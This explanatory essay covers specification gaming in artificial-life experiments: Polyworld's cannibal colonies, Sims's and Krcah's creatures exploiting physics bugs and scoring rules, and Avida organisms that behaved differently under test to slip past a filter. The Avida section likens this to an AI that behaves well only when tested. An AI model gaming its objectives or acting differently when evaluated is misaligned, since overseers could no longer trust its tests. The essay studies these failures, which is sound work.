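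Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, started the network version with an organism that grew to ten parallel processes, called "cells". Two cells handled reproduction, and eight sensory cells gathered information. In early tests evolution always eliminated the sensory cells, according to the news report *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*. Joseph Hart then found bugs in the sensory system's code. In the next test the organisms kept evolving without losing their complexity, and Ray announced that "our first goal has been met".

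Taylor called this a partial success, because Ray's team had also added new kinds of mutation and operations for inserting, deleting and exchanging code. The operating system imposed these on the programs, which Ray acknowledged was a change from his earlier philosophy. Standish later reported that the team had kept the many-celled organisms from reverting to single cells, but had not got them to become more complex.

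## Why did Polyworld's creatures live by breeding, killing and eating one another?

Unlike Tierra's programs, the creatures in Larry Yaeger's Polyworld had to eat. They could eat food that grew on the ground or the remains of other creatures. Some lived in stationary colonies, where they mated with, killed and ate their relatives. These colonies had worried Yaeger, who called their members "indolent cannibals".

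Yaeger's program gave every newborn a supply of energy without taking any from its parents, so each child was an extra source of food. This flaw is the usual explanation for the colonies, but one of Yaeger's own experiments suggests that food was not the main reason for them.

### How creatures gained and lost energy

A Polyworld creature saw its surroundings as a single row of coloured pixels. Its brain also received its energy level and a random number, and seven of its neurons controlled the seven actions. Genes determined the general layout of the brain, along with traits such as size, strength, top speed and lifespan. Yaeger calculated the energy that a creature used in each time step roughly as follows:

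energy used = strength × (cost of actions + cost of brain + fixed cost)

An action used more energy when the neuron controlling it was more active. A creature that barely moved therefore used less energy than one that ran at full speed, but it still used a fixed amount, plus the energy its brain required.

Each creature had two stores of energy. Its health energy kept it alive, and its food value determined how much energy its body would provide after death. Eating added to both stores and activity drained both, but an attack reduced only health energy.

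Predation would have worked badly with a single energy store. To kill a victim with 80 units, an attacker would have had to destroy all 80, leaving nothing to eat. With two stores, the victim's health could fall to zero while its food value stayed near 80.

A creature could attack any other that it overlapped, whether or not the other fought back. The damage depended on the attacker's health, strength and size, and on how strongly its fighting neuron fired. Creatures also had to overlap to mate, so one that never met a willing partner left no descendants, even if it ate well.

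Creatures typically lived for about 500 time steps and had their first offspring after about 100.

### Energy from nowhere

Yaeger wrote that the indolent cannibals had reduced their world to almost a single point by staying so close to their relatives. He thought a large colony seen from above looked like Conway's Game of Life, a program in which cells on a grid switch on and off depending on their neighbours.

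These colonies were most common in the early versions of Polyworld, before Yaeger made parents supply their offspring's energy themselves.

He did not publish the amounts, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a newborn has 100 units of energy and uses 5 before an adult kills it. Each parent uses 2 units to mate, and killing and eating the child uses 6. Under the later rule, each parent also gives the child 50 units.

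| | Free births | Parents pay |
|---|---|---|
| Energy that parents give the child | 0 | 100 |
| Cost of mating, both parents | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of killing and eating the child | 6 | 6 |
| Energy from the carcass | 95 | 95 |
| Net result for the adults | +85 | −15 |

When a birth takes no energy from the parents, the adults gain 85 units, which they can use to stay alive and produce the next child. When the parents must supply the child's energy, they lose 15 units, exactly the amount the adults and the child used on their activities, so a colony that ate only its own young would gradually starve.

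One parent could still gain under the later rule. If it gave 50 units and then ate the whole carcass, it would gain 37 units overall, while its partner would lose 52. The fix therefore did not rule out cannibalism, but any gain now had to come from another creature.

### The experiment without carcasses

Yaeger tested whether the colonies depended on cannibalism by changing the program so that dead creatures left nothing to eat. The colonies still emerged, and he concluded that their main benefit was a ready supply of mates. In *PolyWorld*, a short text for the 1993 Ars Electronica festival, he called the word "cannibal" "somewhat of a misnomer".

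Yaeger's conclusion makes sense given how mating worked. A creature that stayed in a crowd overlapped with potential mates all the time, while one that wandered off had to run into another creature whose mating neuron was active at the same moment. Eyesight probably did not help it much, since Yaeger noted that the early populations behaved in ways that would have suited blind creatures equally well.

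The experiment is good evidence that colonies could form without cannibalism. It does not show how much the extra food from carcasses helped, because Yaeger did not report how many runs he did or how often colonies appeared with and without that food. He also did not say whether the creatures kept killing one another when they could no longer eat the dead.

He also did not say whether parents in these runs already lost energy when they produced offspring. If they did, the result strongly supports his explanation, because neither births nor carcasses could have given the colonies free energy. If they did not, he had removed only one of the ways a colony could gain free energy.

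The colonies were almost certainly real. Yaeger saw them in several simulations, and his recordings include one. But he was changing the code almost continuously, and he admitted that even he would struggle to reproduce many of the early results precisely.

### How the story changed

More than a decade later, Yaeger gave food a larger role in his explanation. On *Polyworld Movies*, he wrote that newborns came with a good supply of energy, so "children became an excellent energy source". He did not mention the experiment without carcasses. But he had not abandoned his earlier view. In the same paragraph, he described the creatures as "more like lazy, umm, maters" and said they had an easy way to find both mates and energy.

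Many people in AI know the story from *Specification Gaming Examples*, researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of cases in which a system meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. According to the entry on Polyworld, giving birth used no energy, and one species mostly mated to produce children that it could eat, or use "as mates to produce more edible children".

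The entry cites Yaeger's original paper but reverses its emphasis. In the paper, mates were the main benefit and food was secondary. The entry also leaves out the experiment that led Yaeger to this view. An anonymous contributor submitted the example, and Boing Boing repeated the wording in an article about the list.

The entry correctly identifies the flaw, which was that the energy in children was not deducted from their parents. Mating used a little energy, as every action did. But the entry also implies that the creatures bred in order to eat, and Yaeger's experiment is evidence against that. Polyworld is also an odd fit for the list, since a self-sustaining population had no stated objective to satisfy.

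### Could both explanations be right?

The energy that the program gave to newborns could have supported the colonies even if no creature ever ate another. This is an inference from Yaeger's rules, not something he reported. Each newborn started with enough energy to live for a while, none of it taken from its parents, and could breed in that time. Its own children then started with a fresh supply.

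Suppose, again for illustration, that a newborn has 100 units of energy, uses half a unit per time step, spends 2 units each time it mates and never eats. If it mates at step 100, it has 48 units left. If it mates again at step 150, it has 21 left and starves at about step 192, having taken part in two births. Since every birth has two parents, two births per creature are exactly enough to keep the population steady. Any food that grew nearby would allow the colony to expand.

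The same colony cannot last if parents have to supply their child's energy. A birth then adds no energy to the colony, and every member keeps using it up. Without food from outside, the total falls until all the creatures are dead.

The two explanations may account for different parts of the behaviour. Access to mates would explain why the creatures stayed together, and free energy why they didn't go looking for food. This fits quite well with what happened after Yaeger changed the rule. He still saw clusters of creatures, including swarms that drifted around the world, but never saw the static populations again. He pointed out that in a moving swarm, mates are close by and the group keeps coming across new food.

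This is not proof, because Yaeger changed other parts of the program over the same period, including the design of the brain. A better test would compare four kinds of world, varying whether births take energy from the parents and whether carcasses are edible. If births that took no energy helped sustain the colonies, static colonies should be common in both worlds with such births and rare in the other two. If mates were all that mattered, the energy taken by a birth should make little difference. According to *Polyworld*, Yaeger's project page, he released the source code of a modernised version in December 2004, so someone could adapt it to run this experiment.

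### What the energy budget changed

Yaeger fixed this with an energy budget, which required any energy a creature received to come from somewhere in the simulated world. A gene determined what fraction of its remaining energy a parent gave to each child, and the child started with the sum of its parents' contributions. Parents that gave more had better-supplied children but kept less energy for themselves. Evolution could adjust the fraction, but every child now took some energy from its parents.

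In his original paper, Yaeger reported that the cannibal behaviour then shrank to occasional outbreaks near the corners of the world. Creatures that steered badly tended to get stuck there, sometimes for long periods, and once enough had gathered, each had plenty of mates within reach. This further supports his view that the colonies were mainly about mating, since they could form wherever something kept creatures close together.

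The budget may still have been slightly out of balance. A carcass normally contained whatever food value the creature had left, but the experimenter could set a minimum. With a minimum of 20 units, a creature that died with 5 would leave a carcass worth 20, and the program would create the other 15.

In principle, parents could exploit this by having children with very little energy. Suppose each parent gives a child 2 units and they kill it at once. With the other energy losses as in the table, they use 14 units in total and get 20 back. With a minimum of 10, they would lose 4 units. Setting the minimum to zero would prevent the exploit completely. Yaeger did not say what minimum he used, and he reported no population that lived this way.

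Polyworld did have a gauge that might have revealed such problems. It compared the food energy entering and leaving the world:

balance = (energy in − energy out) / (energy in + energy out)

This figure should settle near zero in a world that conserves energy. Yaeger considered it an important check on a run, but he gave no readings for the cannibal populations. It is unclear whether he had this measure at the time, or whether he could have used it to detect the births that took no energy from the parents.

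Later versions of Polyworld deliberately loosened the energy budget. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns, 2011) describes a version in which every action uses less energy when the population is small and more when it is large. This helps a small population recover and stops a large one from overloading the computer. The subsidy shrinks as the population grows, whereas the free energy at birth had brought more energy into the world as births increased.

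### Other easy ways to live

The cannibals were one of several early populations that survived with very simple behaviour. The first successful population, the "frenetic joggers", lived in a world without barriers, where a creature that crossed one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Food and mates were so plentiful that the joggers could find both by running straight ahead.

In worlds with solid edges, "edge runners" circled the boundary. Some died and became food for those behind them. A runner could find a mate by changing speed, turning round or stopping. In one run, the runners evolved to keep moving for most of their lives and then stop near the end, when they could have three or four offspring with others passing by.

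Edge runners also benefited from the population limit Yaeger had set to keep the simulation manageable. Once the population reached the limit, further matings produced no children. The edge runners bred fast enough to reach it, which prevented creatures with other habits from reproducing, so they could take over without being better at finding food or surviving.

Griffith and Yaeger tried to soften this effect by bringing back the written score that Yaeger had used to get populations started. In *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011), they limited the population to 300. When two creatures mated in a full world, the program killed the creature with the lowest score to make room for the child. Griffith and Yaeger state that a self-sustaining population has no fitness function, but under this rule the score still influenced who survived. Yaeger, Griffith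 and Sporns dropped the rule because it risked biasing evolution, and instead adjusted how much energy the creatures used.

The "dervishes" evolved in a world where crossing the edge killed them instantly. They turned in circles, which kept them away from the edge but still brought them to food and mates. Their movements hardly changed for hundreds of generations, although their aggression did. Yaeger saw waves of fighting spread through groups of dervishes as newcomers arrived from neighbouring areas, and compared this to tit for tat, the strategy of treating others as they last treated you.

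Yaeger had assumed that evolution was bound to make use of vision, yet none of these ways of life required it. More demanding behaviour appeared after he redesigned the creatures' brains. Some creatures circled food while they ate it and others followed one another around, though the program specified neither behaviour.

Even then, evolution often stopped at a fairly simple solution. Yaeger and his colleagues ran ten simulations with natural selection and paired each with a control in which births and deaths happened at the same times, but the program chose at random which creatures bred and which died. They measured the complexity of activity in the creatures' brains with a formula that gives high values when different parts of a brain do different things but still influence one another.

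For about the first 4,000 time steps, complexity rose faster with natural selection than in the random controls without it. It then levelled off in the runs with selection, and by about step 7,000 the controls had overtaken them. In seven of the ten simulations with selection, complexity stayed roughly stable for the rest of the run. The researchers thought this happened because the creatures had found a way of life that was "good enough", so most further changes to their brains would have done more harm than good.

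A world's rules for supplying energy could also change behaviour without creating free energy. Griffith and Yaeger put food in two bands at opposite ends of the world. When they divided the food 70 to 30 between bands of equal size, the creatures in the bands also split 70 to 30. When they divided it 80 to 20, the creatures split 76 to 24. If too many creatures gathered in the richer band, they ate all its food and the other band became more attractive.

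Griffith and Yaeger then changed how the program replaced food. Until then, each new piece had appeared in one of the two bands at random, more often in the richer one. Under the new rule, food always grew back in the band where a creature had eaten it. Nearly all the creatures ended up in the richer band, because its food never ran low, however many of them ate there.

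## How did Karl Sims's virtual creatures exploit their simulated physics?

Polyworld created energy from nothing whenever a creature was born. Some of Karl Sims's virtual creatures also gained free energy, but from errors in the simulated physics. Others exploited the way Sims scored them without breaking the laws of physics. His program chose which creatures to copy by their scores, so an exploit only had to raise a creature's score to spread.

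### How Sims bred the creatures

Each genome was a network of nodes. A node specified one rigid block's size, the kind of joint that attached it to its neighbour, and how far that joint could bend. Links between nodes determined where the next block went. A node that linked to itself produced a chain of similar segments, and several links to the same node produced matching limbs.

Every node also contained a small control circuit, so each copy of a limb had its own copy of the circuit. Sensors measured joint angles, contact and, for some tasks, the direction of a light. Other units combined these signals or generated rhythms, and their output set the forces at the joints.

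Sims usually started with 300 random genomes. The program grew a creature from each one and tested it for about ten simulated seconds. It then kept the best fifth and replaced the other 240 with offspring of the survivors. Creatures with higher scores had more offspring. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

Sims scored each task differently. Walkers earned points for horizontal speed, and jumpers for the greatest height that their lowest part reached. For swimmers, he gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so that a single push at the start would not be enough.

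Many creatures did roughly what Sims wanted. Swimmers paddled, wagged their tails or wound through the water like snakes, while land creatures shuffled, hopped or moved like inchworms.

### Falling instead of walking

Some of Sims's first land creatures were tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some of these somersaulted to travel further. Suppose a uniform tower is 10 metres high. When it falls flat, its centre moves from 5 metres above its base to 5 metres to one side. Over a ten-second test, it averages 0.5 metres per second without walking. A tower twice as high would score twice as much.

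Falling was also easy to evolve because it requires only height and a slight imbalance, not the coordinated limb movement needed for walking. Most creatures in a random population go nowhere, so a single fall could be enough to put one in the top fifth.

Sims therefore let each creature settle before he scored it. The program applied gravity but switched off friction and the creature's own forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking, so any creature that was going to topple did so before scoring began. A tower with a flat, level base should still have stayed upright and might have pushed itself over later, but Sims described no creature that did this.

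Taylor and Massey, who rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000, had similar trouble with scores. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes swimmers that gave one strong push and then drifted to a halt. They beat most of their random competitors, and the population often got stuck with them because no small mutation led to anything better. Giving more weight to late movement, as Sims had done, helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often.

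Some of their other creatures started the test folded up and then unfolded in one direction. This shifted the centre of mass, which was the measure of distance, but the creatures did not keep moving. Taylor and Massey tried other measures, such as the distance travelled by whichever body part had moved least.

### Krcah's jumpers

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, bred creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. According to Lehman and colleagues, this produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. But it sometimes produced tall towers that never moved and scored well because their centre of gravity was already high.

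Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start. A motionless tower now scored almost nothing, because its bottom block stayed on the ground. In the new runs, some very tall creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before.

Krcah watched the creatures and found that they were falling rather than jumping. Each had a heavy "head" of a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Its score was the height of the foot, because that had been the lowest block at the start.

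The second score failed because it kept measuring the same block after the creature had turned upside down. Sims's jumping score would avoid this if the program checked which part was lowest at every moment. The head would be near the ground while the foot was in the air, so the creature would score very little.

### Contests for a cube

Sims also made creatures compete in pairs for a cube placed between them. After eight simulated seconds, the program measured how far each creature was from the cube and calculated:

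score = 1 + (opponent's distance − own distance) / (opponent's distance + own distance)

If one creature finishes 0.5 metres from the cube and its opponent finishes 1.5 metres away, the first scores 1.5 and the second 0.5. If the first creature also pushes its opponent back to 4.5 metres, its own score rises to 1.8. A creature also gets a bonus for touching the far side of the cube, which rewards wrapping around it.

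Falling over also worked in contests for the cube. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles describes exceptionally tall creatures that won by toppling onto the cube before their opponents could reach it. Sims let the contestants settle first, as he had with the walkers, and placed each one behind an imaginary plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so taller creatures had to start further back. This made falling less useful, but some later contestants still reached out as they fell forward and landed on the cube.

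In most runs, Sims evolved two separate populations, and each creature faced the best member of the other population's previous generation. Some creatures pushed their opponents away, while others covered the cube with their bodies. One large creature nudged the cube aside and pinned its smaller opponent down. Several two-armed creatures used one arm to bat the cube sideways into the other.

When Sims later played the best creatures from different runs against one another, the overall winner was a two-armed creature that moved the cube away very quickly. It narrowly beat a single long arm that used its light sensors to follow the cube.

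Sims did not program the creatures to block or grab, but neither behaviour was an exploit, because he had deliberately given points for keeping an opponent away. He hoped that competition would produce more interesting behaviour than a fixed task. In some runs, the lead switched many times as each population evolved a response to the other's strategy, somewhat like Tierra's hosts and parasites. In others, one population found a good strategy early and the other never caught up.

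### Swimming on calculation errors

The twitching swimmers exploited errors in how the simulator calculated movement. Sims first used Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and treats speed and force as constant during each one. Witkin and Baraff (1997), in *An Introduction to Physically Based Modeling*, illustrate this kind of error with an object that should travel in a circle. Each step moves it in a straight line to a point slightly outside the circle, so it spirals outwards. Shorter steps slow this drift but never eliminate it.

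A weight bouncing on a spring shows how the same error creates energy. Roussel (2019), in *Symplectic integration methods*, proves that each step of Euler's method multiplies the weight's total energy by

1 + *h*<sup>2</sup>*k*/*m*

where *h* is the length of the step, *k* is the stiffness of the spring and *m* is the mass. Take a 1 kg weight, a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, and steps of 0.02 seconds. Someone stretches the spring by 0.1 metres and lets go:

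| Step | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.100 | −0.200 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.096 | −0.400 | 0.541 |
| 3 | 0.088 | −0.592 | 0.562 |

In the first step, the program calculates the weight's new position from its old velocity, which is zero, so the weight stays where it is and the spring keeps all its energy. But the program also uses the spring's force to speed the weight up, giving it 0.02 joules of kinetic energy without taking any from the spring.

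The energy should stay at 0.5 joules, but it grows by 4% per step and reaches about seven times that value after one second. With steps half as long, it still reaches nearly three times the correct value. With a spring 100 times weaker, the weight bounces ten times more slowly and its energy grows by only 2% in a second. Fast movement therefore creates far more false energy than slow movement.

The formula suggests that twitching small parts worked so well because a lower mass makes the error larger, although a creature's joint is not simply a spring and water would absorb some of the energy. Sims also limited the force at each joint according to the cross-section of the blocks, so small parts were strong for their weight and could change direction quickly.

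The story of the swimmers comes from a paper by Lehman, Sims and colleagues, published 26 years after Sims's original work. His writing from 1994 supports it in general terms. He warned that evolving creatures would "inevitably" find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors. He called this a "lazy and often amusing" way to debug a simulator, though not the most practical one. On his project page, Sims also mentions a video of outtakes showing unexpected ways of cheating.

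By the time he published, Sims was using a more accurate Runge–Kutta method, which calculates the forces several times within each step and shortens the step when the estimated error is too large. A Runge–Kutta method can still get the energy slightly wrong. In an example from Harvey Mudd College's course notes, *Differential Equations*, a simulated weight on a spring slowly loses energy instead of gaining it. A swimmer could not exploit an error in that direction by twitching.

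A much simpler repair can also work. Roussel shows that the energy no longer grows steadily if the program updates the position first and then uses the new position to calculate the force. The energy still fluctuates a little, but less with shorter steps.

### Collisions that threw creatures into the air

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a bug in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the bug launched it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare these creatures to impossibly strong grasshoppers.

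Hayles describes another group that grew paddles and moved by hitting their own bodies with them. This would not work in real physics, because the paddle and the body push on each other with equal and opposite forces, which cancel out. The simulator handled momentum incorrectly, so the blow moved the whole creature. This may have been the same bug that launched the jumpers, but the descriptions are too brief to tell.

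Nick Cheney and his colleagues met a similar problem with soft robots. The robots in *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) had bodies built from small cubes, or cells, with a default limit of 1,000 that was higher in some runs. Some cells swelled and shrank rhythmically like muscles, while others were passive and either soft or stiff. Each run had a population of 30 and lasted 1,000 generations, and robots were normally scored on how far their centre of mass travelled.

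To save computing time, the simulator adjusted the length of its time steps to the size of the robot. It assumed that robots with few cells were more stable and gave them longer steps. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and this is how they moved, according to Lehman and colleagues:

1. During one long step, the robot's lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision.
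2. The program pushed the cells back out with an upward force.
3. This force gave the robot energy that it had not spent, and the robot bounced.
4. Repeated bounces made it vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

The length of a time step can greatly affect how much energy a cell receives from the ground. A cell moving down at 1 metre per second sinks up to 1 mm in a step of 0.001 seconds, but up to 10 mm in a step of 0.01 seconds. If the ground pushes back like a spring, a cell that sinks ten times deeper receives 100 times as much energy.

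Cheney's team increased the damping where robots touched the ground, raised the minimum robot size, and changed how the program chose the time step. Their 2013 paper describes robots that gallop, inch and jump, but does not mention this exploit. Lehman and colleagues say such omissions are common because researchers usually publish only the experiments that worked in the end.

### A bad score or a faulty simulator?

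Krcah's somersaulting poles, like the falling towers, exploited a flawed scoring rule and would have scored well even in a perfect simulation. Cheney's vibrating robots depended on a faulty simulator, as the twitching swimmers did.

Faults in a simulator are easier to define because its behaviour can be compared with real physics. A programmer doesn't need to know how a creature should walk to check whether the simulator creates energy from nothing. Such a check would not have caught Krcah's poles, which broke no physical law. He had to watch them to discover that a creature could score highly without jumping high.

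Some repairs keep faulty results out of the breeding population without fixing the fault that caused them. Taylor and Massey used a commercial physics program, and some of their creatures moved so violently that the program's errors built up until body parts flew off in all directions. The researchers could have used shorter time steps, but that would have slowed every test. Instead, they stopped testing any creature that moved impossibly fast or triggered too many of the program's warnings.

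Taylor and Massey thought a careful enough score could presumably rule out all the behaviour they did not want. But they had hoped to describe a task in general terms and let evolution work out the details, and every extra rule in the score took them further from that goal.

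## How did Avida's organisms get past a test meant to stop them improving?

Sims and Krcah wanted their creatures to get better at a task, but some scored well without getting better at it. In Avida, Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population from getting better at copying itself, but it kept improving until he had changed his method twice.

### How Avida's organisms earn processor time

Ofria joined the team that built Avida in 1993. As in Tierra, each organism is a program with its own simulated processor, and it reproduces by copying its instructions one at a time into memory it has set aside. An Avida organism can also read in numbers, process them and output a result. The usual language has 26 instructions, and any sequence of them will run, though most do nothing useful. The copying instruction occasionally writes a random instruction instead of the right one, and most mutations arise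 this way.

The world has a fixed number of cells, each with room for one organism. A newborn usually goes into a nearby cell and replaces any organism already there, so a type spreads by filling cells faster than its rivals. Organisms normally cannot read or write one another's code, which rules out parasites like Tierra's.

A program can speed up its processor by performing logic operations on 32-digit strings of ones and zeros. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, a program doubled its speed by performing NOT, which swaps every 0 and 1. The hardest operation, EQU, marks the places where two strings agree, and it multiplied the speed by 32. A program could earn each reward only once in its life, and only if it got all 32 digits right.

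Suppose a program needs 400 steps to copy itself, and performing NOT adds 20. At double speed, the 420 steps take as long as 210 did before, so the program reproduces about 1.9 times as fast.

The software checks only the answer, not how the program reached it. Ofria and Wilke recall in *Avida* that the inputs originally had 16 digits, and that organisms evolved to guess at random because guessing often took less time than working out the answer. The team stopped this by switching to 32 digits, which cut the chance of guessing a particular answer from 1 in 65,536 to about 1 in 4.3 billion.

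### Why Ofria wanted replication rates to stay the same

Ofria was studying how organisms evolve to cope with high mutation rates. One way is to become robust, so that most mutations do little harm, and this can help them more than copying quickly. Suppose a fast program makes ten copies in the time that a slow one makes six. If mutations ruin 80% of the fast program's copies but only half of the slow one's, the fast program leaves two working offspring and the slow one leaves three.

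In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) found that slower-copying programs in Avida can beat faster ones when mutation rates are high. They evolved 40 pairs of populations, with one population in each pair mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made these types compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower type won in all 12 cases once the rate was high enough. They called this "survival of the flattest" because, on a graph of fitness, a program that tolerates mutations sits on a low, flat hill instead of a high, steep peak.

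A population that evolves the ability to perform a new logic task reproduces faster whether or not it has become more robust, so it is difficult to tell which change made it successful. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria tried to separate the two effects by blocking every mutation that raised an organism's replication rate.

Ofria's program paused whenever a mutation occurred and ran the mutant alone in a test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the program deleted it. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population. He presumably had to keep the slower mutants because he was studying the harm that mutations do.

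### Recognising the test

Replication rates stayed constant at first but then started to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same input numbers in every test. They had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. The test therefore measured no replication and let them through, and they reproduced as usual in the population.

Lehman and colleagues do not describe the code that did this, but it could be built from Avida's instructions, which let a program compare two numbers and run different instructions depending on the result. The program would not have to identify the test numbers exactly. If its check also matched one random set of inputs in 1,000, it would fail to copy itself only about once in 1,000 attempts, which would barely slow its reproduction.

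The strategy may have evolved in two steps. First, a mutation that stopped a program from copying itself on the test numbers could persist by chance, because it would make hardly any difference in the population. The program's descendants could then evolve to perform new tasks without the filter detecting their faster replication. This would explain why replication rates did not rise immediately.

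The filter may have preserved the strategy once it existed. If Ofria's program measured parents in the same test, a parent that played dead would have a measured replication rate of zero. Any mutant that lost the strategy would copy itself during the test, so the filter would measure it as faster than its parent and delete it.

In an earlier account, Zimmer (2005), who interviewed Ofria for a magazine article, writes that the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, not that they stopped replicating. Either behaviour would have got them past the test, since an organism that only skipped its new tasks would have copied itself no faster than its parent. Ofria could have caught organisms that stopped replicating by deleting every mutant that made no copy in the test, but that rule would have missed organisms that only skipped their tasks.

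### Performing a task only some of the time

Ofria then gave the test random inputs with the same distribution as those in the population. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program could do this without its own source of randomness, for instance by performing a task only when an input is odd.

A simple model shows why this can pay. Suppose a mutant performs a new task with probability *q*, and the task doubles its copying speed. The mutant passes the test only if it happens not to perform the task there, so its chance of passing is 1 − *q*. In the population, it then copies itself 1 + *q* times as fast as the others on average. Compared with an organism that never performs the task, its expected number of descendants after *n* generations is

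(1 − *q*)(1 + *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *q* is one half, the mutant has a 50% chance of being deleted and, if it survives, reproduces 1.5 times as fast. Its expected number of descendants is 0.75 times the normal number after one generation but 1.125 times after two.

| Chance of performing the task | Chance of passing | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
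| 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 1.13 | 3.8 | 29 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.19 | 0.36 | 2.5 | 61 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mutants that always perform the task never pass the test. Those that perform it 90% of the time usually fail too, but the few that pass reproduce so quickly that they more than make up for the failures by the fourth generation.

Repeating the test would not solve the problem. If the filter tested each mutant ten times and deleted it for performing the task even once, a mutant whose *q* was one half would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, but the gain would still outweigh the loss after 18 generations.

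The model leaves out chance, which could wipe out a new lineage early, and it slightly overstates the benefit. An organism that copies itself at double speed in half its cycles is only about 1.33 times as fast overall, because the fast cycles take up less of its time. With that figure, the gain outweighs the loss in the third generation instead of the second. Avida also changes an organism's speed only when it divides, which delays the benefit further.

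A more serious simplification is that the model tests each lineage only once. Ofria's filter tested every mutant, and Ofria and Wilke note that most offspring are mutants when genomes average one or more mutations per generation. Suppose every offspring is a mutant, but its new mutations have no effect. With *q* at one half, the outcome depends on how the filter obtained the parent's replication rate:

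- If it used the result of the parent's own test, that result was always slow, because the filter would have deleted a fast parent. The filter then deletes half of the offspring, and the lineage shrinks, since 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
- If it tested the parent again each time, it deletes only the quarter of offspring that perform the task when their parent does not. The lineage then grows by 12.5% per generation, since 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125.

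Even with the parent's old result, the lineage would grow if fewer than two-thirds of offspring were mutants. At an average of one random mutation per offspring, about 63% would be mutants, just under that limit. The strategy could therefore survive repeated testing, but not under all conditions.

### Measuring organisms in the population

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the population. His program deleted any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer get by with replicating slowly in a test and faster in the population, because the program now measured them in the population.

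The evidence for this is Ofria's own testimony. He co-wrote the account by Lehman and colleagues, and he had told Zimmer about the unchanging test inputs years earlier. Unlike Ray's account of Tierra, neither gives replication rates or lists an evolved program, so nobody can check the details in the same way.

The date is also uncertain. In the blog post *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Muehlhauser (2021) likens the organisms to an AI that behaves well only under test, and places the episode in the research that led to the 2001 paper. But Zimmer wrote in 2005 that it had happened "not long ago", and quoted Ofria as saying "I can't get them to stop adapting". Ofria may have been joking, or he may not yet have found the solution.

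### Why playing dead needs no foresight

Zimmer writes that the organisms had "tricked" Ofria, who joked that they said "Let's play dead" when they recognised a test. The organisms did not need to know they were being tested. Those that failed were deleted, so they could not learn from it, and those that passed only had to follow their inherited instructions.

If 1,000 mutants can all copy themselves faster than their parents, but only one also happens to stop copying when it reads the test numbers, the filter deletes the other 999. The survivor passes both traits to its offspring. Over many generations, random mutation and selection alone may produce a population that looks as if it had worked out how to deceive the experimenter.

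The filter favoured slow copying in the test, while competition for cells favoured fast copying in the population. Together, these two kinds of selection favoured programs that copied slowly only in the test.

### Mutation rates that evolved too low

In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) used Avida to test whether evolution keeps mutation rates high enough to supply useful mutations in the future, as it presumably would if it could plan ahead. They ran populations of 3,600 organisms for about 15,000 generations at 15 fixed mutation rates, with 50 runs at each rate. Every rewarded logic function doubled an organism's speed. Populations with about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation were the fittest.

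The researchers then allowed the mutation rate itself to evolve. Some populations started with a rate of 10 and others with 0.001, but both groups ended up far below 4.6. In those that started at 10, the rate fell past the best value. The table shows final fitness relative to the original organism, and the last column gives the number of doublings needed to reach it.

| Mutation rate | Final fitness (log<sub>10</sub>) | Equivalent number of doublings |
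|---|---|---|
| Fixed at about 4.6 | 14.45 | 48 |
| Evolving, starting at 10 | 4.61 | 15 |
| Evolving, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 | 4 |

Low rates won because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. A high mutation rate produces defective offspring immediately, while a useful mutation may not appear for many generations. Clune and colleagues demonstrated this with a competition between two types that differed only in their mutation rates. One had the best long-term rate, and the other never mutated, so it could not improve. The type that never mutated drove its competitor extinct in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations.

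The outcome depended on how hard it was to reach a better program. In standard Avida, a lineage often has to pass through less fit versions before it reaches a fitter one. When the researchers built a simpler world without such "valleys", populations evolved mutation rates close to the best rate, but when the valleys were wide, the rates fell far too low. The decline also reinforced itself, because useful mutations took longer to appear as rates fell, which gave organisms with even lower rates more time to take over.

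The researchers tested the effect of waiting by starting one organism with the best mutation rate on the far side of a valley. A type with a quarter of the best rate took over in 24 of 250 ordinary competitions, but never when its competitors had this head start.

Engineers have the same problem when they let mutation rates evolve in programs that search for good designs. *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (Kumar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addresses it by applying each mutation rate to a group of candidate solutions and judging the rate by the group's best result.

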